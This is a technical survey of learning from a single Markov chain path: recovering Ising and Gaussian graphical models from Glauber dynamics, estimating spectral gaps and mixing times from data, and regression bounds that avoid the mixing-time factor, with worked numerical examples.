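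Suppose instead that spin i has two neighbours, j and another spin, both with coupling 0.5 and both currently +1. A redraw of spin i then gives +1 with probability 0.88, so it flips and flips back with probability 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.105. If x_j is −1, the effects of the two neighbours cancel and the probability is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The sequence j, i, i, j is therefore about 2.4 times as likely as i, i, j, j. If the two neighbours start with opposite values, i, i, j, j is more likely by the same factor. The learner therefore again needs a squared difference, which it gets from sequences of eight flips.

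The test misses an edge between two spins that have no other neighbours, because the chance of flipping there and back is the same for both values of x_j. With coupling 0.5, it is 0.73 × 0.27 either way. Once the test has found all the other edges, only such pairs and isolated spins remain. These mix quickly, and the learner can find the pairs from how often two spins agree over the path.

The table compares the three theorems. Their constants do not depend on n, and none of them assumes that the chain mixes.

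| Result | Model | What the learner observes | Updates | Time to find the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bresler and colleagues, 2014 | Ising | every update | order n log n | order n² log n |
| Gaitonde and colleagues, 2024 | order k | every update | order n log n | order n² log n |
| Gaitonde and colleagues, 2025 | Ising | only changes of value | order n log n | order n² log n |

From flips alone, the time to find the graph grows polynomially with d, and estimating the couplings takes about 2^d n more time. The method also works for Metropolis dynamics, a common alternative to Glauber dynamics that proposes a flip and accepts it with a probability that depends on the neighbours. A conference version appeared in the summer of 2026 as *Learning Ising Models from Evolutions (Extended Abstract)*. Neither version covers interactions among three or more variables.

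### Real-valued variables

The same approach works for Gaussian graphical models, in which the variables are real numbers with a joint normal distribution. An update replaces x_i by a weighted sum of its neighbours' values plus fresh normal noise. If there are two variables, and each update sets one of them to 0.999 times the other plus noise of variance 1, the chain's relaxation time is 2,000 updates. A learner can still estimate the weight by fitting a line to pairs made up of the other variable's value and the updated variable's new value, because the noise in each update is independent of the past.

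With more variables, the learner has to find the neighbours. The difficulty depends on d and on κ, the strength of the weakest edge, which is a normalized coefficient between 0 and 1. Tirukkonda, Rayas and Dasarathy gave the first algorithm with a guarantee in *Local and Mixing-Based Algorithms for Gaussian Graphical Model Selection from Glauber Dynamics* (2024). The algorithm looks at short windows of the path and needs on the order of d³n/κ⁵ updates, up to logarithmic factors, if the variables have comparable scales. But their assumptions limit the neighbours' influence so strongly that the chain mixes fast when d is bounded.

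*Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed these assumptions. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time on a path of on the order of nd³ log(n/δ)/κ⁵ updates, however slowly the chain mixes. Under similarly general conditions, an exhaustive search succeeds with about d log n/κ² independent samples but takes time n^(Ω(d)), and nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can do as well. The path thus makes a fast algorithm possible, but that algorithm needs far more data when edges are weak. Shen and colleagues say that its constants are too large for practical use.

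The factor 1/κ⁵ comes from the windows. A window is informative only if no other neighbour of i updates in it, and the learner cannot check this without knowing the neighbours. When edges are weak, the windows must be very short to keep the effect of these updates below the signal, and the useful patterns are rare in such short windows. *Mixing-Free and Signal-Optimal Learning of Gaussian Graphical Models from Glauber Dynamics* (Tirukkonda and Dasarathy, 2026) avoids windows by proposing a set of neighbours for i and testing whether any other set improves the prediction of x_i. If the proposed set contains all the true neighbours, the learner can account for their changes without guessing when they occurred.

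One version of their method needs about nd²/κ² updates, up to logarithmic factors, without assuming anything about mixing. For κ = 0.1, the factor that depends on κ falls from 100,000 to 100. Shen and colleagues proved that any learner needs at least order n log n/κ² updates, so the dependence on κ is optimal apart from logarithms. But the learner again has to search through sets of variables, and with 1,000 variables and three neighbours each, there are about 166 million candidate sets for every variable.

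## Estimating the mixing time from the data, 2015 to 2026

Learners of graphical models can ignore the mixing time, but the bounds for general Markov chains contain the mixing time, the spectral gap or the β-mixing coefficients. A learner that does not know these numbers cannot tell what its bound guarantees. Karagulyan and Alquier point out that if a learner assumes a spectral gap of at least 0.1 and the true gap is 0.05, its guarantee may be false. If the true gap is 0.9, the guarantee holds but is far too pessimistic.

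A learner that could restart the chain from any state could estimate the mixing time by running many short paths from each state and comparing where they end. Usually the learner has only one path. In 2015 Hsu and colleagues gave the first procedure that computes, from one path of a reversible chain on a known finite set of states, an interval that contains the mixing time with a chosen probability.

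### The gap from one path

In the long run, a reversible chain moves from x to y as often as from y to x. The matrix with entries

L(x, y) = π(x)P(x, y) / √(π(x)π(y))

is therefore symmetric, and it has the same eigenvalues as the transition matrix P. The learner estimates π(x)P(x, y) by the share of steps that go from x to y, and π(x) by the share of time the path spends in x. It averages the resulting matrix with its mirror image, which makes it exactly symmetric, and calculates the eigenvalues.

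Suppose 1,000 pairs of consecutive days from the two-day weather chain contain 670 dry-dry pairs, 80 dry-wet, 80 wet-dry and 170 wet-wet. The diagonal entries of the estimated matrix are 670/750 = 0.893 and 170/250 = 0.68, and the other two are both 80/√(750 × 250) = 0.185. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.573, so the estimated gap is 0.427, compared with a true gap of 0.4.

Symmetry is important because an error in a symmetric matrix moves its eigenvalues by no more than the size of the error. Without symmetry, an error of size e in a matrix with |X| states can move an eigenvalue by as much as order e^(1/|X|). For 100 states and e = 0.01, that is about 0.95.

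### How long the path must be

Let γ be the gap and π_min the stationary probability of the rarest state. After n steps, the error in the estimated gap is at most of order 1/√(γπ_min n), up to logarithmic factors. The estimate is useful only if this error is small compared with γ itself, which takes a path of order 1/(γ³π_min) steps.

In *Estimating the Spectral Gap of a Reversible Markov Chain*, Levin and Peres (2016) reduced the required path length to order 1/(γπ_min). Their method applies the same estimator to every a-th state of the path. The gap of this thinned chain is 1 − (1 − γ)^a, which is roughly aγ as long as a is at most 1/γ. The learner has 1/a as many steps, but from a chain with a gap about a times larger, so the absolute error stays about the same and the relative error falls by a factor of about a.

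With γ = 0.02 and a = 32, for example, the thinned chain has a gap of 0.476. If the estimate of that gap is off by at most 0.05, the resulting estimate of γ is between 0.017 and 0.023. A direct estimate of γ with the same error would be worthless. Since the learner does not know γ, it tries a = 1, 2, 4 and so on until the estimated gap of the thinned chain exceeds 0.31. The gap is 0.276 at a = 16, so the learner normally stops at 32.

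For a chain with 100 equally likely states and a gap of 0.02, the 2015 bound gives 12.5 million steps and the 2016 bound gives 5,000, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

No method can do much better. Hsu and colleagues consider a chain that mostly stays where it is and occasionally jumps to a random other state. A second version leaves one special state about half as often, which halves the gap. The two versions behave identically until the path reaches the special state, and any state could be the special one, so the learner has to see them all to tell the versions apart. Visiting every state takes on the order of |X| log|X|/γ steps. In the example, a path of 5,000 steps makes about 99 jumps and misses about 36 of the 100 states. Visiting all 100 takes about 25,900 steps on average, roughly five times as many because of the logarithm.

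Rare states impose a separate lower bound of order 1/π_min on the path length needed, even when the chain mixes fast. For example, suppose two chains each have a common state that leads to a rare state with probability 0.001. The first chain returns from the rare state to the common one with probability 0.999, so its gap is 1. The second returns with probability 1/2, so its gap is 0.501. With probability 0.78, a 250-step path that starts in the common state never reaches the rare one, and such a path contains no information about which chain produced it.

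Highly accurate estimates require even longer paths. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains*, proved that an estimate with relative error ε requires on the order of |X|/(γε²) steps. With |X| = 100 states, a gap of γ = 0.02 and an error of ε = 0.1, that is about 500,000 steps, ignoring constant factors.

### A confidence interval

The error formula depends on γ and π_min, which the learner is trying to estimate, so the learner cannot use it to compute an error bar.

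Hsu and colleagues solve this problem with the Markov property. Whenever the path visits x, its next step is a fresh draw from row x of the transition matrix, whatever happened before. The error in the estimated row therefore depends on how often the path visited x, which the learner can count, and does not depend on the mixing time. The procedure has four steps:

1. The learner estimates each P(x, y) as (N_xy + 1/|X|)/(N_x + 1), where N_x counts the visits to x and N_xy the steps from x to y, and attaches an error bound to each estimate.
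2. It calculates the stationary distribution of the estimated matrix and how strongly that distribution reacts to small changes in the matrix.
3. It forms the symmetric matrix from these estimates and reads off the gap.
4. It carries the errors from the first step through the other two, which gives an interval for the gap and one for each stationary probability.

If the path never visits some state, the error for that row is infinite and the interval contains every possible gap. A path of identical examples therefore produces an interval that is correct but useless. This works only because the learner has a list of all the states and can tell that some are missing.

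The intervals are wide. On the weather chain, if the observed frequencies equal the true ones, the 95% confidence interval for the gap still includes zero after 10,000 days. It is 0.4 ± 0.13 after 100,000 days and 0.4 ± 0.03 after a million. The usual large-sample approximation gives about ± 0.06 after 1,000 days, but it has no guarantee at any particular length. Earlier practical methods had similar limits. For instance, *Non-asymptotic confidence intervals for MCMC in practice* (2012) gives a formula that converts an estimated gap into a mixing time as if the estimate were exact.

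Once the intervals for γ and π_min have positive lower limits, the learner can put these limits into the original error formula to get a second interval, which is narrower for long paths. The learner can also use the intervals to decide when to stop collecting data. It recalculates them whenever the path length reaches a power of two, and stops when they are narrow enough compared with their lower limits. The kth check is allowed a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), so the total is at most δ.

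### Using the interval in a learning bound

The inequality t_mix ≤ ln(4/π_min)/γ gives an upper limit on the mixing time. After a million days of weather, the learner knows with 95% confidence that γ is at least 0.367 and π_min at least 0.244, so the mixing time is at most 7.6 days. Because the mixing time is a whole number, the limit is 7 days, compared with a true value of 3.

The learner can now use Yu's blocking bound, because every chain satisfies β(a) ≤ 2 × 2^(−a/t_mix). To keep the replacement term at or below 0.01, a learner that knows the weather chain exactly can use 28-day blocks, while one that has only the interval needs 143-day blocks. The second learner gets 3,496 odd-numbered blocks instead of 17,857, and its guaranteed accuracy is about 2.3 times worse. It must also add the 5% chance that the interval is wrong to the bound's failure probability, but its guarantee no longer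 contains any unknown number. The same path can supply both the interval and the training data, because the two failure probabilities add.

### Bit strings

These methods treat the states as unrelated. On n-bit strings, the updating walk has a gap of 1/n and every string has probability 2^(−n), so even the improved bound requires about n2^n steps, which is 21 million for 20 bits and about 10³² for 100 bits. A learner that knows how the walk moves can find its mixing time without data. The coupon collector's argument gives n ln(n/δ) steps, or 152 for 20 bits and δ = 0.01.

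Without assumptions about the chain, the path must be exponentially long. Suppose the 20-bit walk is altered so that it leaves one unknown string a billion times more slowly than usual. The stationary distribution then puts 99.9% of its weight on that string, and the mixing time is enormous. But a path of 152 steps from a random starting string reaches it with probability at most about 1 in 7,000, and until then the data look exactly like data from the ordinary walk. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues call the problem intractable for exponentially large state spaces without further assumptions. They suggest studying chains with a known structure, such as those whose transition rule splits into a few factors.

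Large state spaces also make the interval slow to calculate, since this takes time of order |X|³. Combes and Touati (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Estimation of the Spectral Gap of a Markov Chain*, estimate the gap of a reversible chain in time proportional to the path length n, with memory of order (ln n)². Most other methods need memory at least proportional to the number of states. The lower bounds on path length still apply to their algorithm.

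### Chains that are not reversible

A chain that tends to go round a cycle in one direction is not reversible. The matrix L is then no longer symmetric, the eigenvalues may be complex, and the ordinary gap no longer gives an upper bound on the mixing time. Wolfer and Kontorovich therefore estimate the pseudo-spectral gap, which Daniel Paulin had introduced in 2015. Let P* be the chain run backwards in time, so that P*(x, y) = π(y)P(y, x)/π(x). The pseudo-spectral gap is

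γ_ps = the largest value, over k = 1, 2, 3, …, of (gap of (P*)^k P^k) / k.

The chain (P*)^k P^k takes k steps backwards and then k steps forwards, and it is always reversible. Paulin proved that

1/(2γ_ps) ≤ t_mix ≤ (ln(1/π_min) + 2 ln 2 + 1)/γ_ps.

A three-state chain shows why k has to vary. State 1 always leads to 2, state 2 always leads to 3, and from 3 the chain either moves to 1 or stays, each with probability 1/2. For k = 1, the combined chain goes from state 2 back to 1 and then forward to 2, so it never leaves state 2 and its gap is zero. For k = 2, the gap is 0.59, and dividing by k gives 0.295. No other k gives a larger value, so this is γ_ps. Paulin's inequality then places the mixing time between 1.7 and 12.8 steps, and the actual mixing time is 3 steps.

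In 2019 Wolfer and Kontorovich needed a path of length on the order of 1/(γ_ps³π_min). They could not shorten it by thinning, because the formula for the gap of a thinned chain holds only for reversible chains. *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2022) reduced the length to 1/(γ_psπ_min) for estimates correct up to a constant factor, but its bound for a small relative error ε is still 1/(ε²γ_ps³π_min). Both papers give confidence intervals that the learner can calculate from the path alone.

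The table ignores constants and logarithms, and its last column treats 0.02 as the gap or the pseudo-spectral gap.

| Result | Chains | Steps for a constant-factor estimate | 100 equally likely states, gap 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, 2015 | reversible | 1/(γ³π_min) are enough | 12,500,000 |
| Levin and Peres, 2016 | reversible | 1/(γπ_min) are enough | 5,000 |
| Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019 | any ergodic | 1/(γ_ps³π_min) are enough | 12,500,000 |
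| Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2022 | any ergodic | 1/(γ_psπ_min) are enough | 5,000 |
| Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019 | any ergodic | \|X\|/γ_ps are necessary | 5,000 |

Even an exact value of either gap determines the mixing time only up to a factor of about ln(1/π_min). Wolfer later removed this factor with a method that does not use eigenvalues. This method may need up to |X|t_mix/π_min steps, which is 10,000 mixing times in the example.

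### The average mixing time

Rare states make the mixing time hard to estimate. The average mixing time t♯(ξ), which is the first t at which β(t) is at most ξ, gives these states little weight.

On the chain with one slow state of probability 0.001, the mixing time is nearly 1,400 steps, while the average mixing time t♯(1/4) is one step. At ξ = 0.0005 the average mixing time is also nearly 1,400, because the slow state's small contribution matters at that threshold. The ordinary mixing time at one threshold bounds the mixing time at every smaller threshold, since the distance at least halves with each further mixing time. The average mixing time lacks this property, so one always has to state ξ.

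Geoffrey Wolfer and Pierre Alquier, in *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time*, estimate β(s) from every s-th state of the path. They compare how often each pair of states occurs s steps apart with how often it would occur if the two were independent:

estimate of β(s) = ½ Σ |share of pairs (x, y) − share of x × share of y|.

The estimate of t♯(ξ) is the first s for which this is at most ξ. A stationary path with length of order t_mix|X|²/ξ², up to logarithms, is provably long enough for the estimate to lie between t♯(3ξ/2) and t♯(ξ/2) with high probability. For the weather chain with ξ = 0.1, these bounds are 2 and 4 days, and the true value is 3.

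The smallest stationary probability does not appear in this bound. If one of 100 states has probability 10⁻¹², estimating the spectral gap may take about a trillion steps, while the new bound for ξ = 0.1 is about a million times the mixing time. The bound also extends to some chains with infinitely many states, because |X|² can be replaced by (Σ √Q(x, y))², where Q(x, y) is the probability of seeing x and then, s steps later, y. But the bound still contains the ordinary mixing time, which the learner does not know, so the learner cannot use the bound to tell whether its path is long enough.

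### Lower bounds from October 2026

Nathan Judd and Amedeo Esposito, in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, show how much of that length is necessary. An estimate counts as a success if it lies between t♯(ξ(1 + ε)) and t♯(ξ(1 − ε)). Their first theorem holds for all ξ and ε up to 1/4 and every failure probability δ below 1/4. It constructs chains on which any estimator that fails with probability at most δ needs more than

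t_mix / (48πe³⁴ξ²ε²) × ln(1/(4δ))

steps of a stationary path, where π is the number 3.14. Estimation is therefore impossible only from paths that are too short. The constant 48πe³⁴ is about 9 × 10¹⁶, so the theorem says how the length must grow and gives no useful number for a particular chain.

The proof uses a register of k bits. At each step, the chain removes the first bit and adds a new one at the end, which equals the removed bit with probability (1 + a)/2. After k steps, it has replaced every bit, and the remaining distance from the uniform distribution is about 0.4a√k for small a. For k = 100 and ξ = ε = 0.1, setting a = 0.0226 gives a distance of 0.09 and an average mixing time of 100 steps. Setting a = 0.0302 gives 0.12 and about 131 steps. To distinguish the two chains, the learner has to distinguish two coins with nearly the same bias, seeing one toss per step. A standard test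 with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 190,000 steps, or 1,900 times the length of the register.

A second construction shows that the number of steps needed also depends on the number of pairs of states. Its chain rarely moves, its |X| states are split into two halves, and the information about its dependence is spread over about |X|² pairs of states. For ξ = 1/20 and ε below about one in a million, any reliable estimator needs on the order of t_mix|X|²/(ε² log|X|) steps. Together, the theorems match every factor of Wolfer and Alquier's bound, up to logarithms. Judd and Esposito leave open whether the factor |X|² is necessary for all ξ and ε, and what happens if the path does not start from the stationary distribution.

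### PAC-Bayes bounds that use an estimated gap

Karagulyan and Alquier put an estimated gap directly into a learning bound. In PAC-Bayes theory, the learner chooses a probability distribution over rules instead of a single rule. Before seeing any data, it fixes another distribution, the prior, and the bound becomes weaker the further the learner's choice moves from the prior. In the simplest case there are M rules, the prior treats them all equally, and the learner picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the path. If the loss is between 0 and 1, the rule's true error then exceeds its observed error by at most

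√(8(1 + ε) ln(M/δ) / (γ_ps n))

with probability at least 1 − δ, apart from a factor that is close to 1 when γ_ps n is large. The pseudo-spectral gap takes the place of the mixing time, and γ_ps n is the effective sample size. Even at γ_ps = 1 the bound is loose, since Hoeffding's inequality gives the same accuracy from one-sixteenth as many independent examples.

The bound also covers some chains whose mixing time is infinite. Suppose each new number is 0.9 times the present one plus normal noise of variance 1. The chain can start arbitrarily far from its typical values, so no fixed number of steps is enough for it to mix. But γ_ps is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. This equals one over the stationary variance, so the learner can estimate it as one over the average square of the observed values. The guarantee for this estimate is weak, since it takes about 7 million steps to ensure a relative error of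 at most 50% with 95% confidence.

For finite chains, Karagulyan and Alquier use Wolfer and Kontorovich's estimator of γ_ps, which makes the bound computable from the path. The bound's confidence level still depends on the unknown γ_ps and π_min, because they affect the probability that the estimate is badly wrong. The learner must also assume that γ_ps is at least n^(−a) for some chosen a between 0 and 1. The learner could avoid the unknowns by using the lower end of Wolfer and Kontorovich's confidence interval instead of the estimate, but the bound would be weaker. For infinite chains in general, no such estimator of γ_ps exists without strong assumptions.

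In their experiments, the chains had 4, 10, 20, 50 or 100 states, and the paths had 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps. The rules were thresholds that label a state 1 if its number is large enough, so there were as many rules as states. Each chain mixed independent sampling with a chain whose gap was close to zero, in one of 21 proportions. With 20 states, the estimate of γ_ps was poor for very short paths and good for long ones, and it was more accurate when the gap was large. They also repeated the estimate on 100 paths of 1,000 steps from chains with 100 states, and it was accurate except when the gap was small.

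For short paths, the bounds with the estimated and true gaps differed, but both were above 1 and so guaranteed nothing. For longer paths, they were nearly equal, except when the gap was very small and even the bound with the true gap became unreliable. For 20 rules, δ = 0.05 and a gap of 1/2, the formula gives an excess of 0.98 at 100 steps, 0.31 at 1,000 and 0.10 at 10,000.

The experiments use ε = 0.1/n^(1/3), which is 0.01 at 1,000 steps. The theorem requires n to be larger than about 50 ln(M/δ)/(ε²γ_ps), which at this ε is at least 1.5 million steps for 20 rules. The plotted values therefore show how the formula behaves but are not guarantees. The theorem does apply with a larger ε. If ε and the gap are both 1/2, about 3,600 steps are enough, and the excess at 10,000 steps is 0.12 with the true gap and 0.15 with an estimated one. The choice a = 0.1 is also restrictive, because at 10,000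 steps it means assuming that the gap is at least 0.4.

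## Regression that avoids the mixing-time factor, 2018 to 2026

When a learner puts an estimated spectral gap into a bound for general chains, slow mixing still reduces the effective sample size. In regression with squared error, this reduction can disappear. In *Learning Without Mixing*, Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018) proved this for linear systems observed along one path, and showed that slower-mixing systems can even be easier to learn.

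### A slow system in one dimension

In the simplest case, the state is a single number that follows the rule

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + η_t,

where the η_t are independent normal shocks with mean 0 and variance 1. For a between 0 and 1, the relaxation time is 1/(1 − a). The learner sees m steps and estimates a by least squares, which gives â = Σ x_t x_{t+1} / Σ x_t². Substituting the rule for x_{t+1} shows that the error is

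â − a = Σ x_t η_t / Σ x_t².

In the long run, x_t has variance 1/(1 − a²), so the denominator is about m/(1 − a²) and the numerator has a standard deviation of about √(m/(1 − a²)). The standard error of the estimate is therefore about √((1 − a²)/m), which falls as a approaches 1.

| a | Relaxation time | Variance of the state | Standard error of â for m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0100 |
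| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.0044 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 0.0014 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.0004 |

A shock affects the state for about 1/(1 − a) steps. When a is close to 1, the shocks accumulate and the state moves far from zero, while each new shock still has variance 1. The term a·x_t is then large compared with the noise. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the noise, because larger shocks enlarge the states in the same proportion.

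Thinning would lose this advantage. If the learner kept only one transition in every 100 at a = 0.99, it would have 100 transitions and a standard error of 0.014, ten times the standard error from using all 10,000.

Slow mixing makes the coefficient easier to estimate but leaves one-step prediction about as hard as with independent data. An error of â − a in the coefficient adds (â − a)²/(1 − a²) to the average squared error of a one-step prediction. With the standard error above, the added error is 1/m for every a, or 0.0001 in all four rows of the table.

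Simchowitz and colleagues also covered systems that never mix. At a = 1, the state is a random walk with no stationary distribution, and the error is of order 1/m instead of 1/√m. For a above 1 + 1/m, the state grows exponentially and the error shrinks like a^(−m). For a = 1.01 and 1,000 steps, a^(−m) is about 1/21,000. They proved that no estimator can beat these rates by more than a constant factor.

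### Why the proof does not need mixing

The error can be split into two factors:

â − a = (Σ x_t η_t / √(Σ x_t²)) × (1 / √(Σ x_t²)).

Each shock has mean zero whatever happened before it, so the running total of x_t η_t is a martingale, meaning its expected next change is always zero. The factor in brackets therefore stays about as large as a single shock, however strongly the states depend on one another. The other factor is small when Σ x_t² is large.

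A mixing argument would show that Σ x_t² is close to its average, which is hard on a slow chain. At a = 0.99 and m = 10,000, the sum typically deviates from its average by 14%, compared with 1.4% for independent states. But a shortfall of 14% increases the error by only about 8%, and an excess reduces it. The proof therefore needs only a lower bound on the sum, which comes from what Simchowitz and colleagues call a small-ball condition. For some block length k, size ν and probability p, it requires

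(1/k) Σ P(|x_{t+i}| ≥ ν, given everything up to time t) ≥ p,

with the sum over i from 1 to k. In words, the next k states cannot all be close to zero, whatever the past. Linear systems satisfy the condition because the shocks spread out the future state around any starting point. Longer blocks allow a larger ν, but the path then contains fewer blocks.

The constants are conservative. For linear systems, the proof uses p = 3/20 and bounds the probability that the sum is too small by e^(−p²k/8) after k blocks. Bringing this bound below 1% takes 1,638 blocks, or about 164,000 steps with blocks of 100.

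For a system with d variables, a matrix A replaces the number a, and the bound depends on how much the shocks move the state in the direction where they move it least. Suppose one coordinate has coefficient 0.99, another has coefficient 0, and neither affects the other. The effect of the first coordinate, which changes slowly, is easy to estimate, but the estimated effect of the second still has a standard error of 0.01 after 10,000 steps. A system that rotates the state without shrinking it never mixes, and its error is of order d log(d/δ)/m.

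*Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) extended the result to systems in which the next state depends on the last p states. Its bound avoids the mixing-time factor, which would multiply the squared error by the larger of p and 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ measures how slowly the influence of past states fades. With p = 8 and ρ = 0.99, that factor would be 100.

All these proofs assume that the noise has mean zero given the past. Suppose the true coefficient a is 0.5, but each shock equals half the previous shock plus new independent noise. Because x_t is then correlated with the next shock, least squares converges to 0.8, and more data does not correct the error.

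### Fresh noise and fixed noise on the resampling chain

In a linear system, the noise creates the inputs. To separate the two, suppose the inputs come from the resampling chain with τ = 50 and have ten coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Each label is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus noise of variance 1. With m independent examples, the excess error (now the average squared error beyond that of the best linear rule) is about d/m for d coefficients, since each estimated coefficient has error variance 1/m.

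A path of 50,000 steps contains about 1,000 different inputs, each held for about 50 steps. If every step has fresh noise, the learner can average the 50 labels of an input, which reduces the noise variance to 1/50. The excess error is then (1/50) × 10/1,000 = 0.0002, the same as with 50,000 independent examples. Least squares on the whole path gives the same result without a separate averaging step.

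If the noise is fixed for each input, all 50 copies of an input have the same label, and averaging them does not reduce the noise. The learner then has about 1,000 independent examples and can reach an excess error of about 0.01, but only if it deletes the repeats. Least squares on all 50,000 steps has an excess error of about 0.02 because the chain stays at some inputs longer than others. Fixed noise is common in practice because it also arises whenever the true relationship is not linear. The gap between the true curve and the best straight line is the same each time the chain visits the same input.

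Even with noiseless labels, a learner cannot recover the coefficients if the path contains too few different inputs. If τ = 10,000, a path of 50,000 steps contains about six. Six equations cannot determine ten coefficients, so least squares has infinitely many solutions. If the inputs have no preferred direction and the learner picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, the total squared error in the coefficients is on average 40% of the sum of the squared true coefficients.

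An exact formula shows how these effects combine. Suppose the inputs are normal and the chain holds each for exactly τ steps, with fresh noise at every step. The expected excess error is then

d / (m − τ(d + 1)),

provided the path contains more than d + 1 different inputs. With τ = 1 this is the formula for independent examples. Dependence removes about τ(d + 1) steps from the sample, here 550, once and for all. Researchers call such an initial cost the burn-in. With fixed noise, the excess error is d/(m/τ − d − 1), and the division by τ never goes away.

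| Steps | Independent examples | Held for 50 steps, fresh noise | Held for 50 steps, fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0022 | 0.11 |
| 50,000 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 | 0.010 |

### The limits for any chain, and for gradient descent

Bresler and colleagues (2020) proved that the same division holds for least squares on Markov chains in general. If the noise may depend on the state, no algorithm can guarantee an excess error below order τ_mix σ²d/T on every chain with mixing time τ_mix, where σ² is the noise variance and T the number of steps. If the noise is independent of the state, the order is σ²d/T, as for independent examples. In both cases, the error also includes a term for what the learner does not yet know about rarely visited directions. This term shrinks exponentially, but on a time scale of κτ_mix steps, where κ ≥ d measures how unevenly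 the inputs cover the directions.

This work focused mainly on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which needs little memory. After each example (x, y), SGD subtracts α(⟨x, w⟩ − y)x from the coefficients w, where ⟨x, w⟩ is the prediction and α is the step size. It outputs the average of the later coefficients. With a constant step size, SGD is optimal up to constant factors on independent examples, but not on examples from a Markov chain.

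When the noise depends on the state, SGD can converge to the wrong answer. Suppose a chain has two equally likely states, one with x = 1 and y = 1 and the other with x = 1/2 and y = 0. The best coefficient is 0.8. If the chain stays in each state for a very long time, SGD fits the current state perfectly, with a coefficient of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, so its average coefficient is 0.5. The bias is smaller for shorter stays, but Bresler and colleagues proved that on some chains it is at least proportional to α, however long the path.

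Thinned SGD, which uses only one example in every K, avoids this bias. When the noise depends on the state, its excess error matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, so on the worst chains no method does much better than discarding most of the data. The logarithmic factor can leave very few examples. For a leftover error of order 1/T², the theorem sets K = τ_mix⌈5 log₂ T⌉. On the resampling chain with τ = 50, whose mixing time is 69 steps, a path of 50,000 steps gives K = 5,451, so the learner would keep nine examples to estimate ten coefficients.

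When the noise is independent of the state, both thinning and plain SGD waste information. During a long stay at one input, the SGD estimate soon depends only on the most recent labels. Bresler and colleagues therefore run K copies of SGD in parallel and average their results. The first copy uses steps 1, K + 1, 2K + 1 and so on, and the second uses steps 2, K + 2, 2K + 2 and so on. Each copy receives nearly independent inputs, and together they use every label. The noise term is then of order σ²d/T, without the mixing-time factor.

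Experience replay, a technique from reinforcement learning, is another way to use more of the data. The learner stores a long stretch of the path in a buffer, drops the beginning, and runs SGD on examples drawn at random from the rest before moving to the next stretch. Bresler and colleagues analyzed it on a chain of d-dimensional inputs with

X_{t+1} = √(1 − ε²) X_t + ε g_t,

where the g_t are independent normal vectors. This chain mixes in order (log d)/ε² steps. Successive inputs point in nearly the same direction, so plain SGD corrects the same part of its error again and again. It needs about d/ε² steps to forget a bad starting point. Examples drawn at random from the buffer point in more varied directions, and replay needs about d/ε steps. For ε = 0.1 that is a tenfold saving. The gain is a factor of about √τ_mix, not τ_mix, and it applies to this chain only.

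The theorem for replay requires ε to be at most 0.21, buffers of at least ε^(−7) examples, and a dimension of at least the fourth power of the buffer size. Even at ε = 0.21, the dimension must be at least about 10¹⁹, ignoring constants. The simulations are better evidence for practical sizes. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, averaged over 100 runs, replay's error began to fall after roughly d√τ_mix steps, and plain SGD's after about dτ_mix.

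### The noise level of a particular chain

Between fresh and fixed noise lie many intermediate cases, which a lower bound for the worst chain does not distinguish. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data*, gave a bound for least squares that adapts to the chain. Let W_t be the difference between the label and the best linear prediction, and V_t the product of W_t and the input, scaled so that the input has variance 1 in every direction. For blocks of k steps, define

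σ² = (1/k) × the largest variance of V_1 + … + V_k in any direction.

After a burn-in, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error is at most a constant times σ²(d + log(1/δ))/n, where n is the number of steps.

On the resampling chain with τ = 50 and fresh noise, the products are uncorrelated and σ² is 1. With fixed noise, σ² approaches 2τ − 1 = 99 for long blocks, and the excess error of least squares on the whole path is about 99 × 10/50,000 ≈ 0.02. If a tenth of the noise variance is fixed and the rest is fresh, σ² is 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 = 10.8, and the excess error is about 0.002. The fixed part contributes 9.9 of this σ², so even a small departure from linearity can dominate the error on a slow chain. Dependence can also reduce the error. If each product has correlation −0.5 with the next, 0.25 with the one after, and so on, the errors partly cancel and σ² is 1/3.

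The variance of a sum of k terms is at most k² times the variance of one term, so σ² is at most k times the variance of V_t. σ² reaches this maximum when inputs and labels are constant within each block, as in the worst-case chains. The bound is therefore consistent with that of Bresler and colleagues, because in their worst case σ² includes the mixing-time factor.

The proof uses Yu's blocks, but replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one of Bernstein's type, which takes account of the variance. If the V_t are single numbers of size at most b, their average exceeds its mean by more than

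2√(σ² ln(1/δ)/n) + 4bk ln(1/δ)/(3n)

with probability at most δ, apart from a small correction for the dependence between blocks. The block length k appears explicitly only in the second term, which shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. For fresh noise, σ² = b = 1, δ = 0.05 and k = 470, the second term becomes the smaller one after about 300,000 steps. With Hoeffding's inequality, the factor k would remain at every sample size.

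### General functions and the length of the burn-in

These results concern linear rules. Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, considered least squares over a general class of functions. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- **The model is correct.** Labels follow y_t = f*(x_t) + W_t, where f* belongs to the class and W_t has mean zero given the past and the present input.
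- **No error hides in a rare region.** For the difference f between any rule in the class and f*, E f(x)⁴ ≤ C (E f(x)²)^α, with C fixed and α above 1. The averages run over the whole path.
- **The dependence fades.** A matrix Γ records how much the past up to each time i still affects the states from each later time j onwards. The square of its norm must grow more slowly than the number of steps T, and for rich classes slower still.

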